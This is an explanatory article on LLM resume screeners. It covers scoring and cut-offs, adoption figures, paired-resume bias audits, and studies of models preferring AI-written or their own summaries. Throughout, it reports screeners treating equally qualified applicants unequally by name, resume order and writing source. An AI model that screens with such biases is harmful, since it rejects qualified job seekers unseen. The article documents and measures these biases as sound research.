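# Resume screening by language models: how automated shortlists can disadvantage equally qualified applicants

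## How language models screen resumes, and what "equally qualified" means

Resume screening is the stage of hiring when an employer cuts applications down to a shortlist of people whom a recruiter will consider closely or invite to an interview. Recruiters once did this entirely by reading, and later with help from keyword-search software. Some employers now use large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write text and answer questions about it. An LLM that scores, compares or selects applicants is called a screener, or evaluator.

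Language-model screeners are better than keyword search at recognizing the same skill described in different words. But they can also respond to things that have no bearing on the job, such as an applicant's name, writing style or position among the resumes, so two people with the same skills, experience and education may fare differently. Most of what researchers know about this comes from controlled tests on invented or altered resumes, because employers and vendors rarely give outsiders access to their systems.

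Employers have a clear reason to want automated screening. Hogarth and McCartney (2026), in *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026*, surveyed more than 1,000 human resources (HR) professionals for the CIPD, the British professional body for HR. Over the previous year, 58% of employers had seen more applications from unsuitable candidates, and only 33% had seen more from suitable ones.

### One application, step by step

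In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) set out a reference design for an LLM screening system and tested parts of it on invented resumes for 14 jobs in India. One job is for a backend software engineer. The employer requires backend experience and three skills: REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), SQL (a language for querying databases) and automated testing. Experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software, is a plus. Suppose someone applies with three years of backend work and all three required skills.

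The system first parses the application, extracting the text from the file and sorting it into employers, dates, skills and education. A mistake here, such as dates scrambled by a two-column layout, carries through to every later step. Roy and colleagues left parsing out of their tests. Next, the system gives the model the resume, the job requirements and the employer's screening rules. The model returns a judgement, which may be a yes or no, a score or a ranking. A rule then turns the judgement into an action, such as "pass everyone above 70" or "pass the top 20". Applicants who pass go to a recruiter. A person may review the others, or the system may reject them automatically.

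The cut-off deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a model can score resumes differently and still shortlist all of them. Roy and colleagues scored each resume 20 times from 0 to 100. The model MiniMax-M3 gave the engineer's resume an average of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were deleted, and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added to the original. When the researchers asked the same model only whether to shortlist or reject each resume, it shortlisted all three versions every time.

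The cut-off score that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. For the last two, even the best cut-off matched those decisions only 78% to 80% of the time (averaging the match on shortlisted and on rejected resumes). An employer who set the cut-off for MiniMax-M3 at 53 would pass both the fully qualified engineer and the version without the three required qualifications. An employer who switched to MiniMax-M3 from one of the stricter models and kept the cut-off of 73 would reject the fully qualified engineer by one point.

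### Four ways of using the model

The oldest of the four methods in use involves no written judgement at all. It matches texts by similarity, as Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, did in a simulation with 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions. An embedding model, which is a language model adapted for this purpose, converts each document into a long list of numbers, or vector. Documents with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. For a job description with vector $d$ and a resume with vector $r$, the system computes the cosine similarity

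$$\cos(d,r)=\frac{d\cdot r}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ranks the resumes by this number and keeps the top slice, in this simulation the top 10%. The method is cheap enough for very large pools. It also gives a recruiter nothing to check except the number, and closeness to the text of an advertisement is only a rough stand-in for fitness for the job.

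In a second method, the model assesses one applicant at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the simplest version. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one job posting and one candidate profile, and accepted only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. Other versions ask for a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, or a checklist that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. In tests by Roy and colleagues, scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than grades did, and grades did better than yes-or-no answers, so a coarse answer can hide differences between applicants that the same model would show on a finer scale.

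The model can also compare two applicants and name the stronger. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two forms. In one, the model may abstain, and should do so when the two are equal. In the other, forced choice, it must pick someone, which is closer to how many real systems work. If the candidates are equal, neither forced pick is wrong, so fairness has to be judged across many such pairs, where each group should be picked about half the time. Ranking a whole pool this way takes many comparisons, since 200 applicants form 19,900 different pairs.

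Finally, the model can receive a list of applicants and pick or rank the best few. This is closest to what a recruiter wants, but it may leave no separate score for the applicants passed over. Roy and colleagues gave their models four resumes at a time and ran all 24 possible orderings, because the order alone can change the pick (an order effect). With pairs and lists, an applicant's result also depends on who else is in the comparison. Scoring applicants one at a time avoids this, but if the employer then sorts the scores and takes the top 20, whether an applicant is shortlisted again depends on the others.

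### How many employers screen this way

Nobody seems to have directly measured how many employers screen resumes with an LLM. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them, and add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. The closest figure is for generative AI, which includes LLMs as well as systems that produce images. According to the outsourcing vendor Stealth Agents, LinkedIn found in 2025 that 37% of organisations were integrating generative AI into recruiting or experimenting with it, up from 27% a year before. That 37% would include organisations that only use a chatbot to draft job advertisements.

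*The State of AI in HR 2026* has the best recent American figures, though they cover AI of any kind. SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, surveyed members of its own research panel for the report in December 2025. HR departments used AI in 39% of respondents' organisations, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. The share using AI in HR was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. Since large employers receive far more applications, the share of applications that go through some form of AI is probably higher than the share of employers that use it. However, SHRM did not weight the answers to match the population of employers, and the report gives the sample as 1,908 people in the text but 1,722 in the description of methods.

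A popular statistic about AI resume screening is misleading. In February 2025, SHRM surveyed 2,040 HR professionals for its *2025 Talent Trends* series and reported that 43% of organisations used AI in HR, 51% used it to support recruiting, and 44% used it to screen resumes. Stealth Agents repeats the 44% as the share of organisations that screen resumes with AI. But for its *2024 Talent Trends Survey Artificial Intelligence Findings* (2024), SHRM put the equivalent question only to people whose organisations already used AI in hiring. If each 2025 percentage is likewise a share of the group before it, about 22% of organisations used AI in recruiting and about 10% (0.43 × 0.51 × 0.44) used it to screen resumes. The 22% fits well with the 27% that SHRM found for recruiting in December 2025.

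Much higher numbers come from companies with something to sell to one side of the hiring process or the other:

- Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) gives 77% of HR teams as regular users of AI, from a survey of more than 3,100 hiring managers. Hirevue sells hiring software.
- MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) gives 73% of employers, from an online poll of 1,000 HR employees in the United States. MyPerfectResume sells help with resumes.
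- Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers for the resume-building company Resume Genius. In it 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking applications.

The gap between 79% and 35% within a single poll shows how much the answers depend on the question. Using AI to schedule an interview counts as using it "somewhere in hiring".

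Claims of nine in ten employers or more are even weaker. Castleman and colleagues repeat a figure of roughly 90% but qualify it with "allegedly." Wilson and Caliskan cite an estimate that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI in hiring. The Stealth Agents page gives what appears to be the same number, credited to the resume company Jobscan, as the share of companies with applicant tracking systems that filter automatically. Such systems, which store and sort applications, were common long before LLMs. The Fortune 500 also includes only the largest American companies by revenue, so it is a poor guide to employers in general. The evidence suggests that between a tenth and a third of American employers screened resumes with some form of AI in 2025 and 2026, with a higher share among the largest, but the portion using LLMs is unknown.

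### Errors that nobody sees

A screener can pass a weak applicant or reject a strong one. An interviewer discovers the first mistake by meeting the applicant, which takes perhaps an hour. After a wrongful rejection (a false negative), nobody interviews the applicant, so the employer never receives evidence that the decision was wrong, and the applicant gets the same form letter whether it was wrong or not. An employer who evaluates a screener by how well its hires perform is checking only the acceptances.

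Employers' own precautions also tend to focus on applicants who pass the screen. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) describes a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half of the employers had added an extra human interview, partly because they had trouble telling real applicants from fake ones. The extra interview catches more of the weak or fraudulent applicants who passed the screen, but it does nothing for those below the cut-off.

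Human review of rejections would help, but it may be uncommon. TechIntelPro's *AI in Hiring* (2025) cites a survey of 1,399 American workers by the resume-building platform Resume.org, which found that 74% of companies let AI reject candidates without human review. HR Dive, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 26% require human oversight of every rejection. Resume.org has an interest in the answer, and the workers it surveyed may not know their employers' settings, so the exact split is not very reliable.

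When a shortlist has a fixed length, the two kinds of error occur together. If there are ten places, each weak applicant who gets one keeps out a stronger one.

### When two applicants count as equal

A researcher has to know how applicants compare before calling a rejection wrongful or a difference in treatment unfair. Real applicant pools do not provide this information, because employers never observe how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and recruiters' ratings are themselves biased. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing resumes whose order, from most to least qualified, is known in advance.

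Their definition starts from a particular job $j$. Divide every attribute that a person could have into a relevant set $X_j^+$ (skills, degrees, years of experience) and an irrelevant set $X_j^-$ (name, race, unrelated hobbies). Write $f(c)$ for the attributes of candidate $c$. Two candidates are equally qualified if their relevant attributes are identical:

$$f(c)\cap X_j^+ = f(c')\cap X_j^+.$$

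Candidate $c$ is better qualified than $c'$ if $c$ has every relevant attribute that $c'$ has and at least one more. For example, a rival with the backend engineer's record plus Docker is better qualified than the engineer. But if two applicants differ only in that one knows Docker and the other knows Redis (a data-storage tool that the employer also lists as a plus), each has a relevant attribute the other lacks, so the definition doesn't rank them. Many real pairs of applicants must be like this. Castleman and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient to establish an order or a tie, but that there may be other ways to establish one.

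To build test cases, researchers collected 186 job advertisements in 25 categories and used LLMs to extract the required and preferred qualifications. They generated a base resume that met exactly the required qualifications, then added preferred ones to make a stronger version and removed required ones to make a weaker version. To make an equally qualified pair, they copied the base resume, reworded it without changing its qualifications, and gave each copy a different demographic signal, such as a name or an award from a professional association for one group. They used two different LLMs to write the variants because a screener may favour text it generated (self-preference).

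Gao and colleagues were stricter and changed only the name within each pair. This ensures that rewording could not have altered the substance, although real applicants never submit identical histories. Roy and colleagues, who varied qualifications much as Castleman and colleagues did, asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to check the results. Average agreement with the intended ordering was 81%, so the experts did not always agree even about resumes written to be plainly better or worse. In all of these studies, "equally qualified" describes what the resumes contain. No resume experiment can establish whether two people would do the job equally well.

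### The paired-resume audit and its human baseline

The standard test for unequal treatment is older than LLMs. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious resumes under distinctively White or Black names. Because the experimenters assigned the names, a systematic difference in callbacks must come from employers' reactions to them, including whatever a name suggests about social class. Resumes with White names received about 50% more callbacks. Gao and colleagues put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, or roughly 9.7% against a base of 6.5%.

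Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in favour of White names in that experiment at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. The 2022 paper's main estimate is 2.1 points. Researchers now use the two experiments as the human baseline for LLMs.

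A recruiter would notice two identical resumes under different names, so field experiments spread the names at random over resumes that differ in their details and compare averages. A model that starts afresh with each request notices nothing, and a researcher can give it both halves of an exact pair. Only the pairs with split decisions then carry information. If the White-named copy alone succeeds in $b$ of $N$ pairs and the Black-named copy alone succeeds in $c$ of them, the gap in percentage points is $100(b-c)/N$. To judge whether it could be chance, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which computes

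$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 60 splits one way and 40 the other. The gap is 2 percentage points, about the size of the human baseline, and the test statistic is 3.61, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Gaps this small take large samples to detect, and Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each model.

### Percentage points, ratios and the length of the shortlist

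A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get through. Subtracting one group's rate from another's gives the gap in percentage points, which can leave a very different impression from the ratio of the two rates. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of 3.2 points meant that resumes with White names succeeded 1.5 times as often. If a lenient screener passed 80% of one group and 83.2% of another, the gap would also be 3.2 points, but the ratio would be only 1.04. Bias audits under New York City's law report a ratio, called the impact ratio, while many experiments report points, so readers need the underlying rates to compare them.

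The length of the shortlist also matters. In a hypothetical example, two groups of equal size are equally able, and their scores follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution). The screener then adds 0.2 standard deviations to the score of everyone in group A, or 2 points on a scale where scores typically vary by 10 points around the average. The employer takes the highest scorers regardless of group.

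| Share of all applicants shortlisted | Group A (with bonus) | Group B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 53.98% | 46.02% | 7.96 | 1.2 |
| One tenth | 11.74% | 8.26% | 3.48 | 1.4 |
| One hundredth | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.52 | 1.7 |

The bonus is the same in every row. As the shortlist gets more selective, the gap in percentage points shrinks, which could look like an improvement, but the ratio rises. This follows from the shape of the bell curve. Near the middle, a small bonus lifts many people over the cutoff, but a great many are already above it. Far out in the tail, few people are above the cutoff compared with the number just below it, so the same bonus increases the number above it by a much larger proportion.

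If we treat the scores without the bonus as correct, we can also use the example to work out how often group B applicants are wrongly rejected. When half of all applicants are shortlisted, about one in twelve of the group B applicants who deserved a place lose it to a weaker applicant from group A. This rises to about one in six when a tenth are shortlisted, and about one in four when a hundredth are. An audit that shortlists a large share of applicants can therefore make a screener look nearly harmless, even though an employer with hundreds of applicants for each opening would get a much more lopsided result.

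## Do models prefer resumes they wrote themselves?

An applicant's choice of writing software could give them an undeserved bonus like the one in the example above. Many applicants now use an LLM (the writer model) to write or polish their resumes, and an employer's screener may run on the same LLM. If models favour their own text, this helps applicants who happen to use the employer's model and hurts everyone else. Here, "favour" and "prefer" mean only that a model picks its own text more often than other text, which it can do without having any notion of itself.

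*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports the main experiment on resumes, which found that most models overwhelmingly pick a summary they wrote over a human's summary of the same person. It is much less clear that using the same model to write and screen matters. The paper reports no comparison in which a screener chose between a human's text and another model's, and tests outside hiring suggest that most LLMs favor LLM-written text in general.

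### One person, two summaries

Xu and colleagues started with 2,484 anonymized resumes from LiveCareer, a resume-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupational categories had written them before LLMs came into wide use, and 2,245 remained after cleaning. The experiment concerned only the summary, a short passage in which applicants describe themselves. It leaves much more room for style than the jobs, dates and degrees in the rest of a resume.

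The researchers removed the human summary from each resume and gave the rest to a model, which wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They did this with nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo from OpenAI; Llama 3.3-70B, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B from Meta; and Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All nine date from 2023 or 2024, so the results describe models that are now old.

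Each model then acted as a screener. It received its own summary and the human one, in random order, and had to answer "A" or "B" when asked which candidate's resume was stronger. It received no job description or other part of the resume. Both summaries described the same person, so if they conveyed the same facts, a screener that responded only to qualifications would not consistently favour either source.

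### Two measures of the gap

The simpler of the two measures, statistical parity, is the difference between two selection rates. Let $S=1$ if the screener's own model wrote a summary and $S=0$ if someone else did, and let $Y'=1$ if the screener picks it. The gap is

$$P(Y'=1\mid S=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0).$$

Because the screener picks exactly one summary from each pair, the two probabilities add up to one. If it picks its own text with probability $p$, the gap between them is $2p-1$. A gap of 98 percentage points means it picks its own text 99 times out of 100, and a gap of 26 points means 63 times out of 100. Xu and colleagues describe the larger gap by saying the screener is "98% more likely" to select its own text, which badly understates it, because the screener picks its own text 99 times as often as the other summary.

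A gap like this could be deserved, since a model may write clearer summaries than the average job seeker. The second measure, equal opportunity, tries to allow for that by counting only summaries that deserved to win. Let $Y=1$ if a summary is the better of its pair. The gap becomes

$$P(Y'=1\mid S=1,Y=1)-P(Y'=1\mid S=0,Y=1).$$

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) had already applied this formula to chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer, a gap of 52 points.

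The difficulty is deciding which summary is better. In place of a true answer, Xu and colleagues tried human raters and a statistical adjustment for writing quality.

The adjustment is a conditional logistic regression, which works within pairs, so anything about the candidate that both summaries share drops out. In simplified form, the odds that the screener picks its own summary are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{other})}=\beta_1+\gamma\cdot(x_{\text{own}}-x_{\text{other}}).$$

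The list $x$ contains measured features of each text, including length, long words, emotional tone, pronouns and other grammatical categories, and two scores for how closely the summary matches the rest of the resume. The coefficients $\gamma$ account for the effect of those features on the screener's choices, so $\beta_1$ is the advantage of the screener's own text when the two summaries have identical measurements. For GPT-4o, $\beta_1$ was 2.305, which means odds of about ten to one. At those odds, the screener picks its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the other summary 9 times, a gap of 82 percentage points.

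### Results against human text

Before adjustment, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26 to 98 points. The next table gives the adjusted gaps, converted from the regression coefficients. Its last column shows results from a second version of the experiment, in which the model revised the human summary instead of writing a new one.

| Screener | Own new summary over human (points) | Own revision over human (points) |
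|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −1 | −6 |

The models with small gaps at the bottom of the table may still choose unfairly. A model that can barely tell one summary from another can't show a preference, and its picks may depend mostly on which summary came first. The regression explained almost nothing about Llama 3.2-1B's choices.

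The adjustment can err in either direction. The measured features don't include whether a summary highlights the candidate's most impressive experience, so the regression would count any real advantage in this as self-preference. But if a screener favours its own text for its long words and formal tone, the regression subtracts that effect, even though it would still disadvantage an applicant who writes plainly. AI and human summaries also tend to differ on many of these features at once, so pairs with identical measurements are probably rare, which would make the 82 points for GPT-4o partly an extrapolation.

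For the human check, 18 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. Three people judged each of six match-ups. Three match-ups compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B with human writers, and the other three compared the models with each other. As screeners, all three models still chose their own summaries over human ones even where the raters thought the human version was better. This is hard to explain if the models were only rewarding good writing.

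However, the raters and the screeners answered different questions. Raters could open the original resume and had to judge which summary represented it more effectively, while screeners saw no resume and had to name the stronger candidate. A rater could reasonably prefer a modest, faithful summary where a screener would pick the one that listed more qualifications. Three raters per match-up is also very few, since the experts Roy and colleagues consulted sometimes disagreed even about resumes that differed in substance.

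### Extra facts in the AI versions

A more serious problem is that the screener saw only the summary, not the rest of the resume. Each model had read the rest before writing its new summary, so it could include facts that the human summary left out.

The paper's sample shows how much difference this can make. The human summary describes a friendly, analytical person who wants to work in customer service and can resolve network problems. GPT-4o's version mentions fluency in English and Twi (a language spoken in Ghana), skill with Microsoft Office, a degree from Ohio State University, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. Screeners were prompted to judge by relevance, skills and experience, so picking GPT-4o's version is sensible. An employer's screener would normally have the whole resume, which would list the degree and languages regardless of who wrote the summary,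 so the effect of the summary alone would probably be smaller.

Length adds to the problem. The limit of 30 to 80 words roughly matched the middle half of the human summaries, but the full range was 3 to 1,216 words, and a quarter had 32 words or fewer. Many short human summaries must have been compared with much fuller AI ones. The regression adjusts for word count and overlap with the rest of the resume, which should correct for some of this, but overlap is only a rough proxy for how many useful qualifications a summary mentions.

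The revision test addresses the problem more directly by giving the model only the human summary, with instructions to improve the wording, keep every claim and add nothing. This also resembles what many applicants do. The gaps shrank but stayed large, at 47 to 69 points for the six models that had shown strong preferences before. They fell most for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B and hardly changed for GPT-4-turbo.

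A light revision also keeps more of the human's phrasing and so contains less AI style to react to, which means the fall doesn't measure how much of the original gap came from extra facts. The models also didn't always follow the instructions. In the sample Xu and colleagues print, GPT-4o stays very close to the original, but Llama 3.2-1B adds a claim about "driving business growth" and drops the applicant's emphasis on managing personnel. Since Llama 3.2-1B slightly disfavoured its own revisions, its lapses can't have produced the main result. Smaller embellishments by the larger models, such as "results-driven", may have contributed to it.

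Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, controlled the facts more tightly. They wrote artificial resumes for 17 occupations, had them reworded or rearranged in several ways, and discarded any version that failed an automatic check for missing facts or new skills. They then compared the scores of pairs of candidates before and after the change. Giving the resumes an AI polish altered 40.4% of the pairwise results from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so wording alone can change which candidate scores higher. But the test measured only how often results changed, not in which direction, so we can't tell from it whether polish helps an applicant whose rivals go without it.

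### When the rival is another model

If models favour their own text specifically, they should also favour it over the text of other models. Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B, with uneven results. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), which compared many more writer models, describes this part of Xu's experiment as limited and heterogeneous. A positive number in the table below means the screener favoured its own text.

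| Screener and rival writer | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Adjusted gap, revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4o against DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.3-70B | 69 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B against DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3-70B | 45 | 5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3-70B against GPT-4o | 2 | −3 | 33 |

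DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o did so by a wider margin. So although DeepSeek-V3 looks like the clearest case of self-preference, both screeners may simply have favored the same text. The revised summaries also suggest a shared ranking, since all three screeners, including GPT-4o itself, put GPT-4o's text below that of whichever rival they compared it with.

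Averaging the results from two models separates self-preference from a preference that both models share. Suppose two screeners both favour model A's text by $d$ points, and each adds $s$ points for its own text. Screener A then favours its own text by $d+s$, and screener B favours its own by $-d+s$, so the average is $s$. Across the three pairs of models, this average runs from about −3 to 9 points for the adjusted gaps and from about 1 to 7 for the revised summaries. Both ranges are much smaller than the 49 to 82 points by which the same three models favoured their own text over a human's.

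The raw gaps average higher for the two pairs that include Llama 3.3-70B, at 31 and 23 points. This could be real self-preference, or it could come from an order effect in Llama. If a screener often picks whichever text comes first, its gap will be near zero when the order is random, regardless of its preference between the texts. Its gap then doesn't cancel the shared preference that appears in the other screener's gap, so the average is too high.

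Measured against the human raters' judgements, the results for rival models were inconclusive, and none was statistically significant. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −21.9 to 47.3.

### The missing comparison

To test whether a screener favours its own text or AI text in general, researchers could have it choose between a human's summary and one by a different model. If GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summary over the human's as often as it picked its own, it would have no special preference for its own text. Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison, because they set each screener's own summary against a human's or another model's. The one exception is a remedy in which two small Llama models vote alongside the main screener, but the paper doesn't report their votes separately.

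To benefit from true self-preference, applicants would need to guess which model the employer uses. But if models favor AI prose in general, almost any capable LLM would provide most of the benefit, and people who write their own resumes would be at a disadvantage.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared how often a model chose its own writing with how often other models chose the same writing, though it didn't use resumes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new descriptions for 109 products and new abstracts for 100 scientific papers. Various models then chose between the human and AI versions, with every pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 88% of the time. Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, which had written neither version, chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% and 95% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 chose its own abstracts 77% of the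 time, and the other two models each chose GPT-4's abstracts 82% of the time.

People did not share the models' preference for AI-written product descriptions. Research assistants who didn't know the source picked GPT-4's version only 28% of the time. They picked its abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time, so GPT-4 may simply have written better abstracts. The human samples were small, and Laurito and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

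In the version that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five models both wrote and screened the texts, which also included film summaries. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used their data to estimate an own-model premium, which is how much more often a screener picks its own model's text after adjusting for how appealing each writer's text is in general and how often each screener picks AI text overall. The premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. (This is about 4 points on the scale used by Xu and colleagues, which counts every shifted pick twice.) By contrast, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

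Żatuchin's method would very likely have detected a premium of five points, but it could have missed one of three points. The film summaries, which had the noisiest data, showed a premium of 5.4 points that fell just short of statistical significance. The paper discloses that Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but others can recompute the estimates from public data. Product listings are not resumes, but the models are closely related to those in the hiring experiment, and Qwen2.5 72B appears in both. The gaps against human resumes probably also come mostly from a preference for AI text that the models share.

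### Recognition, familiarity and shared taste

Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that models prefer their own text because they can recognize it, which comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and separately asked each model which summaries it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. After the researchers used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, their accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

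They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs on one of two collections of articles. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, and it made none for Llama 2 on either. Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

For resumes, the evidence for recognition is indirect. Xu and colleagues do not report testing whether the screeners could identify their own summaries. The gap narrowed when they told screeners to disregard whether a human or an AI had written the text, and they take this as support for recognition. But that instruction concerns AI authorship in general, so it should reduce a general preference for AI prose just as well.

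Wataoka and colleagues propose familiarity instead. An LLM assigns a probability to each word of a text given the words before it, and perplexity summarizes how surprising the whole text is to the model. For a text of $n$ words (strictly, word fragments),

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Text a model wrote itself generally has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers, and found that four of six models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Whether those four models had written the answer themselves made little difference. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the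 largest self-preference.

Familiarity would explain why a screener favours other models' prose, since LLMs learn from similar material and write in similar ways, but it may not fully explain self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), compared outputs with similar perplexity and still found self-preference, clearly on programming tasks and barely on medical ones. It was also stronger for outputs that the model correctly identified as its own, which supports recognition as an explanation.

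*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in this debate, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then graded their own and one another's sets. Because the elements were already written, no model could leave traces of its style. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average grades. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good each model's sets were and how strict each grader was, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same grade.

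But among sets of matched quality, those labeled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labeled as another model's. The label had this effect whether or not it was true. A resume normally arrives without such a label, so this bias should matter little in hiring unless the software records which tool the applicant used.

The experiment with story elements also provides little evidence about a preference based on style, because it deliberately removed style, which was most of what varied in the resume experiment. Żatuchin reports that in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting two competing answers in the same style reduced measured self-preference by a third to a half. Recognition and familiarity may both play some part, but the resume evidence best fits a preference for AI style that many models share, plus perhaps a small additional preference for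 the screener's own version of that style.

### Uncertainty that looks like self-preference

Chance explains some earlier findings of self-preference. If a model can't tell which of two answers is right, it will sometimes pick its own wrong one. A model that chose at random would do so half the time, and a study that counted those picks as self-preference would report a rate of 50%.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this with a control. They take a question that the judge answered badly and find another model that also answered it badly. The judge compares each bad answer with the same reference answer. Let $p_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that it votes for its own bad answer over the reference, and $p_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for the other model's bad answer. The self-preference on that question is

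$$p_{\text{own}}-p_{\text{other}}.$$

On a set of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% and other models' inferior answers about 32.7%, so only the difference of 4.9 percentage points counted as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier experiments, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The evidence for self-preference was especially weak in the summarization task of Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. Self-preference remained in about half of the results overall, especially for some of the larger models.

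Cutting the resume gaps by 90% on this basis would be a mistake, because guessing has the opposite effect on the measures Xu and colleagues used. A screener that chooses at random picks its own summary over the human's half the time, so it scores zero on statistical parity. It also scores zero on equal opportunity, because it agrees with the raters equally often whichever summary they prefer. Guessing therefore hides a preference on these measures and cannot create one, so it doesn't explain a screener that picks its own text nine times in ten.

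Another obstacle is that resume summaries, unlike mathematics problems, have no correct answer to check against. On tasks that call for more judgement, Roytburg and colleagues found smaller reductions, of 83% for translation, 79% for open-ended instructions and 68% for truthfulness. For these tasks they used a panel of other LLMs to judge which answer was better, as *Beyond the Surface* had done. In a resume study, that would be close to circular. If LLMs in general favour AI prose, the panel would tend to rate the AI summary higher, and a screener's bias against human writers would look like good judgement.

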